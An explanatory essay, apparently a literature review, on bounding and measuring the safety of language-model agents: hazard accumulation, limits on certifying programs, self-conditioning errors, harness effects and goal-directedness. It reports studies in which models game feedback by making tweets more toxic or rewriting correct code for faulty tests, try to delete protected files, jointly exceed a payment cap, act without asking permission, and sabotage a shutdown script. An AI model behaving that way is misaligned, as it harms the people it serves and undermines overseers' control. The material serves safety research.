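The formula requires the lower limit e to hold after every history without a violation. Shen and colleagues assume such a limit, but their experiments measure average violation rates, and an average of 1% could come from an agent that is perfectly safe in most situations and very unsafe in a few. The formula also covers only whether a violation ever happens. That is appropriate for erasing the only copy of a database, but if an agent sends a clumsy email, its owner cares more about how often this happens than about whether it ever does.

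### Whether the risk can fall fast enough

An agent could in principle run forever without a violation if its hazards kept falling. They must fall quickly, however. Since 1 − h is never more than exp(−h), the chance of surviving n opportunities is at most

exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

If the sum of the hazards grows without limit, the agent's chance of never committing a violation is zero. If the sum is finite and no single hazard equals 1, that chance is positive.

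Suppose the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving n opportunities is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which comes to 1/(n + 1). A violation is therefore certain in the long run, even though the hazard goes to zero. If the hazards are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is one half. Starting later in the same sequence, at 1/10,000, raises that chance to 99%.

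Nothing obvious would make a real agent's hazards follow such a sequence. Developers can repair faults as they find them, but new software, users and tasks bring new ones. A growing history may also push the hazard up. Shen and colleagues show that if the hazard stays above some fixed level once the context passes a certain length, the probability of a violation approaches certainty as opportunities accumulate. A clean record lowers people's estimate of the hazard without lowering the hazard itself. Even then, someone who starts by treating all violation rates as equally likely should, after 300 clean runs, put the chance of 300 more at only about 50%.

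A check before each action helps more, because it can stop a violation that the model has already proposed. If a filter catches 99% of violations and so lowers the hazard from 0.001 to 0.00001, the chance of a violation reaches 63% after 100,000 opportunities instead of 1,000. But any filter that leaves a constant hazard, even one with a statistical guarantee, only postpones the violation.

Shen and colleagues propose a deterministic check that allows an action only if it satisfies every active rule. The check could reduce the hazard to zero for the rules it covers, but in their design a language model must first identify the rules in the conversation and recognise when they apply. They accept that some risk remains if this step fails.

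The surest way to keep the sum finite is to limit the number of opportunities. An agent that can delete files on only 100 occasions, with a hazard of at most 0.0001 each time, has at most a 1% chance of ever deleting the wrong one. An agent that isn't allowed to delete anything has zero hazard for this violation, as long as the software enforcing the restriction works.

### What a finite rulebook can certify

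Someone could read an agent's programs before they run instead of watching the agent. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them, each of any finite length. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. For example, the gatekeeper can show that a program performs a forbidden operation by stating the step at which it does so, because anyone can run the program up to that step.

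Pérez-Acle proves that no pair of rulebooks can sort all programs correctly for any of three common kinds of rule.

| Rule | Can certificates expose every violation? | Can certificates clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A leak is hard to certify because a leaking program can look like a slow one. If a program has published a line for one value of the secret and nothing yet for the other, it may be leaking the secret or it may need more time. Watching a program also can't settle whether it follows the rule about answering requests, because it may still answer a customer who has waited for a year, and answering a thousand customers doesn't prove that it will answer the next.

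One program in the paper checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when the paper appeared in November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran the program up to about two million and it never performed the operation, but this does not prove that it never will. A proof of the conjecture would let the gatekeeper approve this program, but it still could not approve every safe program. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, somebody can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook approved this program, the search would succeed and the program would be unsafe. The rulebook therefore never approves it, so the search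 never succeeds and the program is safe. Adding the program as a special case creates a new rulebook, which fails to approve another safe program built in the same way.

These results assume that programs have unlimited time and memory and can carry out any computation, that the rule is about what a program visibly does, and that every verdict needs evidence a machine can check. A rule about a program's text, such as "contains no delete command", is easy to check.

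A time limit also makes the check possible, since the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit and see what happens. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. If one were, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and uses the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the 24-instruction programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is reassuring about accidents, but an agent's programs are not random, and an attacker who knows how long the test runs can write a program that stays safe until the test ends.

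The gatekeeper can also work without sorting programs perfectly. It needs a checkable list that contains every program it must approve and none that it must reject, and it may reject other safe programs. Operating systems already do this with a verifier that admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe. This approach sacrifices some usefulness. Pérez-Acle also examined every possible model of a very small machine and approved only those with no forbidden operation. This crude rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

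### Systems that modify themselves

Some agents can edit their own instructions or harness, so a certificate for the current version may not apply to later ones. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting result, states that no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies the theorem to programs that modify themselves and concludes that no procedure can decide, for every such program, whether it keeps its safety status.

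The proof assumes that a fixed rule turns each program into its successor, and that the result depends only on what the program computes, not on its code. It also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe. This excludes prohibitions such as "never delete a file", which a silent program obeys. The same argument covers these too, as long as the successor rule preserves the safety status of some programs and changes that of others.

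A corollary in the paper has a more serious problem. It states that, under the same assumptions, no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. But in the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modified version answers at most input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is correct.

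The corollary does hold for some other modifications. Suppose a program is safe if it answers input 0, and the modified version responds to input 0 as the old version responded to input 1. A program that answers input 0 may not answer input 1, and no method can decide whether it does for every program, because such a method would solve the halting problem. We can therefore easily predict whether a program stays safe after some kinds of self-modification, but no general method can predict this for others. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if developers permit only a small, fixed set of changes.

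### Restricted systems and machines that halt

All these impossibility theorems concern the worst case. Großmann accepts that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee. But developers rarely need a procedure that works for every possible agent. They can design an agent so that its safety is easy to prove, as engineers do with a lift whose doors cannot open between floors. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict agents in this way. That is probably true of general-purpose assistants, but many businesses could manage without an agent that can run arbitrary programs.

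Gumbau Mezquita discusses another reply, a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI systems to finite machines that always halt, so that someone could in principle check them exhaustively. The harness of a language-model agent can ensure that the agent halts by cutting off each run after a set number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita objects that although a search can determine whether one fixed finite system is safe, no procedure can do so for all possible finite systems. This objection seems weak for a developer who wants to deploy one particular system, unless that system can turn itself into others that nobody has checked.

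The size of the search is a stronger objection. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different inputs of just 1,000 tokens, so nobody could finish the search, even though the problem is decidable. Risk also accumulates across runs even if each run halts, because a business that uses an agent starts a new run as soon as the last one ends.

### When the intended bounds move

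The theorems all assume that the definition of a violation stays fixed, but people change their minds about what they want, partly because of the systems they use. For example, an assistant might have to ask before accepting any meeting, until its user, after six months of trivial questions, tells it to stop asking. That may be a sensible decision, or the assistant may have worn the user down by asking too often.

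Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that people form many of their preferences through interaction. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to users' feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. This shows influence on a very large scale, though changing the tone of someone's posts is far from changing their values. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system changes the preferences that people later use to judge it.

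Kanwal and Tran include a person's preferences in the control problem, so that an AI system's actions and the design of the interaction affect what the person wants and believes as well as the outside world. One of their constraints is that the person, judging by the preferences they hold at the end, should not regret the whole course of events. A manipulative system could satisfy this constraint by changing those preferences, so Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation. A stricter test, which they attribute to Carroll and colleagues (2024), requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Few useful policies would pass this test, although doing nothing always does.

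A bound that follows the user's wishes too closely gives no protection. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a safety criterion would approve everything if it adapted to whatever the system did. It seems better to fix the bound for each certificate, let people revise it through a process the agent doesn't run, and then check the agent again. For instance, a company could review its assistant's permissions once a year without asking the assistant for a recommendation.

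### Bounded alignment

Minai (2025) concludes in *Bounded Alignment* that perfect alignment is the wrong expectation. The name comes from bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited knowledge and time make satisfactory decisions rather than perfect ones. An agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, even if it isn't the best possible. People apply the same standard to well-behaved humans and trained animals.

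Minai's argument is about usefulness rather than computability. A robot that looks after nursing home residents has to handle situations nobody foresaw, so it needs to set its own subgoals, revise its plans and keep learning. The same abilities would allow it to deceive or disobey, and continued learning could erase the good behaviour it had when it left the factory. Minai recommends teaching ethical principles in stages from the start of training, as with children, instead of adding them to a finished model. Minai's position paper doesn't test whether such training works better.

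Aiming for an agent that almost always behaves acceptably is more realistic than guaranteeing its behaviour for all time, but "almost always" has to be stated as a rate. A person who makes one unacceptable decision in 10,000 may be a good colleague. If a million copies of an agent have the same rate and each makes one decision, about 100 of those decisions will be unacceptable. If the copies share a flaw, many of them may fail in the same way at once. People also don't rely on good character alone when the stakes are high. For example, a company that trusts its accountant may still require a second signature on large payments.

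## Experiments comparing single answers with behaviour in a loop

Measurement is the only way to find out how often an agent behaves acceptably. The easiest method is to score a model's answers to separate questions, so it matters how well those scores predict its behaviour in a loop. Several experiments have tested the same models on separate questions and in a loop.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving models up to five attempts at each task. In the usual test, Pass@5, a model makes five independent attempts and passes if any succeeds. In Seq@5, the model makes its attempts in sequence, and after each failure it receives its earlier attempts and feedback, such as details of the failed tests. On HumanEval Pro, a set of programming problems, the gap between the best and worst of four models was 10.8 percentage points with independent attempts and 51.7 points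 with feedback. On AdvancedIF, which tests how well models follow complicated instructions, feedback narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7.

Anyone who uses Pass@5 to choose a model for work with feedback could therefore choose badly. Yen and colleagues simulated buyers who tried the four models on ten HumanEval Pro problems and picked the best. Buyers who used Pass@5 got a model that solved, on average, 70.8% of new problems with feedback. Buyers who allowed three attempts with feedback got one that solved 96.8%, and their trials cost less.

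The samples are small, with 40 problems in HumanEval Pro and 30 in AdvancedIF. The feedback also sometimes revealed things a real user may not know, such as the output a test expects, so part of the improvement comes from extra information. This extra information doesn't explain why models given the same kind of feedback had such different results. Some models resubmitted an attempt unchanged, and some revisions fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke something that had worked.

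### Errors that lead to more errors

If steps failed independently, a model with 99% accuracy per step would have about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether steps are independent. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on.

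This decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even for these very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a record full of wrong sums makes further wrong sums more plausible.

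Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 5% afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. Self-conditioning adds errors only to runs that already contain one, so a test that starts each question with no earlier errors in the context can't detect it.

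Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. This may be because their reasoning never referred back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

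Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as a property of current models, not of the underlying architecture, and also found it in more realistic tests, including simulated web shopping. A model can easily ignore its old answers when each turn is a new addition problem, but this is harder for a coding agent, because its earlier mistakes may be in the files it is still editing.

### Rewriting a sentence fifty times

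An agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes also works from its earlier output, even if nothing new arrives from the environment. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) studied a simple case in which a model with 8 billion parameters transformed a sentence, then transformed the result, and so on for 50 rounds. A second program scored how similar two sentences were in meaning, on a scale adjusted to match human ratings, where 1 meant identical.

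When the instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural and preserve its meaning exactly, each version stayed close to the previous one, with similarities between 0.82 and 0.95. Similarity to the original, a sentence about the power of music to connect people, dropped at first and then settled near 0.75. When the instruction was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea, similarity between successive versions was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and the text never settled.

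The instruction had a role similar to the strength of the correction in the heated room, which determined whether an error shrank or grew. The evidence comes from one model and one starting sentence, though, and it is not surprising that a text keeps changing when every step has to contradict the last. The careful instruction gave the more useful result, because the text moved some way from the original before it stabilised. Someone who compared only successive versions of an agent's notes could miss such a change.

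### When feedback rewards the wrong thing

Feedback can also lead an agent to improve a measure at the expense of what the measure leaves out. When this happens during use, without any change to the model's weights, it is called in-context reward hacking. Pan and colleagues identified it in 2024. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Pan's group had GPT-4 revise tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In another of the group's tests, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files in order to complete more of its task.

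Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with four models that are now old. Toxicity tended to rise over the rounds in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. With no real trend, it would rise in about half of the runs, so the share for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence. However, the average trend was statistically significant for all four models. GPT-3.5 judged how engaging the tweets were, so the results may not carry over to real readers. Still, a toxicity test of each model's first tweet would have missed the rise.

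Wrong feedback can also make good work worse. *COBALT* (2026) describes coding tasks in which some test cases are incorrect and the model cannot edit them. A model that has already written a correct program should leave it unchanged, but even the latest models changed correct programs to satisfy faulty tests in a considerable number of cases. An agent needs to use feedback, as in the experiments of Yen and colleagues, but also to recognise when that feedback is wrong.

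Agents can exceed a limit on a total even when each action is permitted. In a simulation in *EAIR* (2026), several agents dealt with customers over one business quarter and could pay them compensation. Each agent could approve up to $20 alone, and the agents had a combined cap of $40 for the quarter, so three payments of $15 would each be allowed but would together exceed the cap. Ten models completed six runs each, and the agents exceeded the cap in 48 of the 60 runs. In 47 of these, several agents had made payments that were each within their authority.

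The simulation also varied the pressure on agents to meet performance targets. Violations occurred in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. Because violations were already common under mild pressure, the agents' main problem seems to be applying a shared total to the next payment. Software that adds up the payments would solve this.

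Repeated feedback doesn't always do harm. *SynAct* (2026) used expert feedback to revise an agent's rules over ten rounds. On TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects, one Qwen model gained 11.4 points after the first round and 20.6 after the sixth. Damage showed little sign of building up from one set of rules to the next. Unlike an engagement score, which doesn't measure toxicity, an expert can point out a harmful side effect.

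### Asking permission in theory and in practice

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) focuses on agents that understand a constraint but violate it to improve a performance measure. A related question is whether agents ask permission as often as their own judgements suggest they should.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses 156 short scenarios to test whether a model chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder, and the proposed action is either to move a thumbnail to the Trash or to delete it permanently. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times. Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools in at most three turns, with the option to ask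 the user a question at any point.

All ten models asked less often when they acted than when they judged proposed actions. The share of cases in which they asked fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Flash-Lite's judgments agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model's, so a company that chose its agent by that score would have got one that almost never asked when it acted.

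The experiment doesn't identify the cause, because the judgement test displayed a proposed action and mentioned permission, the task did neither, and the two used different response formats. Pochampally found that presentation can greatly affect a model's choices even without tools. Across five equivalent ways of posing the same question, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

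Safer choices of action explain little of why the models asked less when they had tools, since two reviewers judged that about 95% of a sample of tool calls did materially the same thing as the proposed action. Acting without asking is not always a mistake. The three students who labelled the scenarios thought the agent should go ahead without asking in 69 of the 149 cases on which at least two of them agreed. The results therefore show that judgements overstate how often a model will ask, but they do not show how often it oversteps.

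Each model used the proposed tool more often in the scenarios where its judgements showed more willingness to act. A test of judgements can therefore help find situations where a given model is likely to go ahead, but it is a poor guide to how often the model will ask.

Clear rules made a large difference. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right decision 97% to 100% of the time. The cases were mostly simple and synthetic, and did not test whether a model still follows a rule after hours of work. But the results suggest that people should write down which actions need approval instead of relying on an agent to infer this.

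### Is long reasoning inherently unstable?

Two papers from early 2026 claim that long reasoning has a built-in limit. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that a single unbroken chain of reasoning must eventually lose its direction, even when the task offers no alternative paths. Let ρ be the model's decision advantage, meaning the probability of the correct conclusion minus the probability of its opposite, given the model's current state. If each step multiplies the difference between correct and incorrect lines of reasoning by a factor of at most η, which is less than 1, then after L steps

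ρ(L) ≤ ρ₀ · ηᴸ

Suppose the advantage starts at 0.9 and reasoning becomes unreliable when the advantage falls below 0.1. The limit is then about 219 steps if η = 0.99 and about 22,000 if η = 0.9999. The theorem's practical meaning therefore depends on η, which Liao does not measure for any language model. Liao also assumes the shrinking itself, stating that it "is not derived here".

That assumption is doubtful. As long as the whole transcript stays in the context, adding tokens cannot make two different transcripts identical, so the information that distinguishes them is still there, although the model may fail to use it. Liao also assumes that no outside signal can fully remove the accumulated uncertainty, but an agent that can run a test or reopen a file often has such a signal.

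In *Limited Reasoning Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a limit by assuming that errors grow. In their model, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor greater than 1 and adds new noise, until the total exceeds a tolerance. They call such growth typical of complex tasks, but they do not measure the factor directly. If the factor were below 1, the error would level off and might never reach the tolerance.

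Liao assumes that differences shrink over time, while Li, Wu and colleagues assume that they grow. Both assumptions can hold in a noisy system, where small errors push individual paths apart while noise gradually makes it harder to tell where each path began. Neither paper shows that language models behave this way.

The experiments add little support. One of Liao's simulations models a walker on a line that sometimes steps backwards at random, and it involves no language model. Liao also ran Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o in a text game, where agents without periodic resets kept returning to the same rooms. However, the experiment stored the models' answers and reused them whenever an agent faced the same options in the same room. An agent that returned to a room would therefore repeat its earlier choice, which alone could cause the circling.

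Li, Wu and colleagues found that success on olympiad-level mathematics problems fell below 10% once a solution had more than about 20 steps. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length may not be the cause. The paper's figures also conflict. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, LLaMA-3-70B solves 12.5% of these problems in one table, while the nearly identical LLaMA-3.1-70B solves 76.8% in another.

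By late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even in 2025, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 of Sinha and colleagues' lookups and additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 could manage no more than six when it had to answer directly. These results show that the limits in these papers don't predict how long a task an agent can complete. They don't refute Liao's theorem, because agents on day-long tasks run tests and consult files, which the theorem excludes.

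An agent that corrects its errors can make many more of them and still finish a long task. If a single error makes the task fail, the agent needs 99.93% accuracy per step for an even chance of completing 1,000 steps. If it finds and repairs nine errors out of ten, it needs only 99.3%. Both papers recommend interrupting long reasoning with resets or summaries.

### The same model in a different harness

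Resets, summaries and retries are usually the job of the harness. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, changing the harness made more difference than changing the model. Their full results, as shares of software tasks solved, also put a different model first under each harness:

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
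| Compressed context and retries | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| The same, plus checks and a return to earlier states | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% |

The differences between models are small enough to be chance in a test of this size, but the 13-point rise for GLM-5.1 is much harder to explain that way. Judging from the logs, moving to the fullest harness seems to have helped mainly because the agent could check its work and recover from errors.

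Zhang and colleagues also collect published results that show larger differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of one set of software tasks with a harness called SWE-Agent and 34% with a general-purpose one. But a harness with more tools isn't always better. The software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

The harness matters partly because it determines which parts of the past the model sees. Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by deleting earlier turns, but Yen and colleagues found that replacing earlier attempts with a summary can lower the success rate. A failed attempt contains an error that the model may repeat, but it also shows what not to try again, so deleting it can send the agent back to an approach that has already failed. A company that changes how its agent compacts its history should therefore test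 the agent again, even if the model is the same.

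## Tests of whether agents are steered by goals

Retesting an agent after every change takes a lot of work. People would need fewer tests if they knew the agent's goal, because they could use it to predict behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Saying that an agent has goal X means claiming that "it acts to bring about X" predicts its behaviour better than a list of its responses does.

Suppose a coding agent runs the tests after every edit. We could describe it with a list of behaviours, such as "after an edit, it runs the tests", or with a goal, "it acts to make the tests pass". Both descriptions predict the same behaviour until somebody renames the test command. An agent that only follows the list would then keep issuing the old command, while an agent pursuing the goal would look for the new one. The goal-directed agent might also delete a test it cannot pass.

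### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies this idea. An observer proposes a utility function, which scores outcomes, and predicts that the agent will favour actions whose outcomes score higher. For a single choice, the predicted probability of action a is proportional to exp(β · U(a)). If β is zero, the observer predicts that all actions are equally likely, and a larger β means the observer expects the agent to pursue the goal more reliably. The observer picks the β that best predicts the agent's actions and compares those predictions with random guessing.

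For example, an agent at a fork takes the path towards a charging station nine times out of ten. The best goal-based prediction gives that path a probability of 0.9 and has an average log score of 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33. Giving each path equal probability scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so assuming the goal improves the score by 0.37. For an agent that chooses at random, the improvement is zero. An agent that avoids the station nine times out of ten also scores 0.37, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the station's position. The paper notes that one might prefer to call such an agent negatively goal-directed.

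When several goals fit the same behaviour, telling them apart requires a situation in which they predict different behaviour. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example in which Schlatter and colleagues told reasoning models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the problems, and most of the resistance disappeared. A goal of finishing the assigned work would predict that change, unlike a goal of self-preservation.

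### Whether the goal belongs to a character, a loop or an observer

Researchers disagree about what has the goal when such a prediction succeeds. On the simulator view, a language model simulates characters, and any goals belong to those characters rather than to the model. *The persona selection model*, from Anthropic, holds that training after the initial stage refines one such character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the model behaves with users. Anthropic is unsure how complete this account is. The model might have no goals of its own and run the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program, or it might have its own agency and play the Assistant for its own reasons.

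The simulator view helps with prediction only if the character is stable. Graham and colleagues asked models each of 175 questions 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. But after extra training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave five incompatible identities when asked "Who are you?". Another version, trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, often answered as Hitler. It was equally likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?", which looks more like a general tendency to bring up Hitler than a character with aims.

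A second view is that the goal belongs to the whole loop of model and environment. In the heated room, the thermometer and heater together correct the temperature, though neither has a goal on its own. This fits Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of purpose. On this view, a harness that reruns a model until all tests pass would be goal-directed even if the model only continues text. Removing the completion check could change the system's goal without changing the model's weights.

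Some researchers treat goals only as a useful way to describe a system's behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" roughly holds that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only better and worse models of its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that neither behaviour nor a model's internals can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness, and instead proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

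These positions are partly compatible, and researchers can test a prediction without choosing between them. But someone who holds the simulator view would retest an agent when new text might change its character, while someone who looks at the loop would retest it when the harness changes.

### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, try to reach a goal square in a maze, one step at a time. The model saw the whole maze as text, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything. The mazes measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from empty rooms to dense mazes with only one route between any two squares. The agent attempted 300 mazes ten times each. A standard search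 algorithm supplied the optimal moves, so the researchers could check every move the agent made.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. One would expect this of an agent that aims at the goal with limited ability. A fixed habit, such as usually moving right, could also produce good scores on some mazes. Arghal and colleagues therefore reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped start and goal. These changes preserve the length of the best route but would defeat such a habit. None made a statistically significant difference.

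Arghal and colleagues also added keys to the mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Where two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, against 75.5% in matching mazes without a key, a difference that could easily be chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that the stated goal doesn't always override this. We can therefore predict the agent's behaviour well by assuming that it acts to reach the goal square, and better by assuming that it is also drawn to keys.

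### What the model's internals add

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent makes a wrong move because it is heading for something other than the goal or because it is mistaken about where the walls are. To separate these explanations, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. Given that activity and a square's coordinates, the probe predicted whether the square held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing.

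The probe was right for about 70% of squares. A simpler linear probe was right for only 39%, which suggests that the model does not store the map in a simple form. The decoded maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked neighbouring squares and showed walls poorly. Still, even in the largest mazes, the best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps off.

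The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the agent did.

| Wall density (0 to 1) | Moves optimal in the real maze | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
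| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across maze sizes, 58% of the wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the 58% suggests. An open square often has one or two optimal moves out of four, so a move that is wrong in the real maze will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The decoded maps also explain the smallest share of errors in the densest mazes, where the agent makes the most errors. Overall, the real maze predicts the agent's moves better than the decoded map does, at 87% against 82.5%. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. Allowing up to ten candidate positions raised the agreement,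 but it would have done so for almost any map, because more moves then count as right.

Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity recorded just before the model's reasoning, and 66.5% using activity recorded just after. Guessing would give 25%. Beyond four moves, the earlier activity gave better predictions, with the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases. The map was also harder to decode from the model's activity after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Reasoning thus seems to shift the model's activity from the layout of the maze towards the next move.

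A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what the probes found, the researchers replaced parts of its activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or goal had moved. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The study therefore shows that the model's activity contains maps and plans, but not yet that they steer its moves.

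### Ability that an agent leaves unused

An agent can also fall short because it doesn't use abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

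Suppose a model is asked to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 17 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 of the possible 2 cm over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1, because the score depends on how fully it uses the skill it has.

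To estimate the models' full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. Blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block cuts the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated the height of one block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. In other tests, the models had to find the most even split of blocks into two towers, or build those towers despite random disturbances.

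In tests of eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, most did not use their full ability. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect the model and not only the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell far short of what it could have built.

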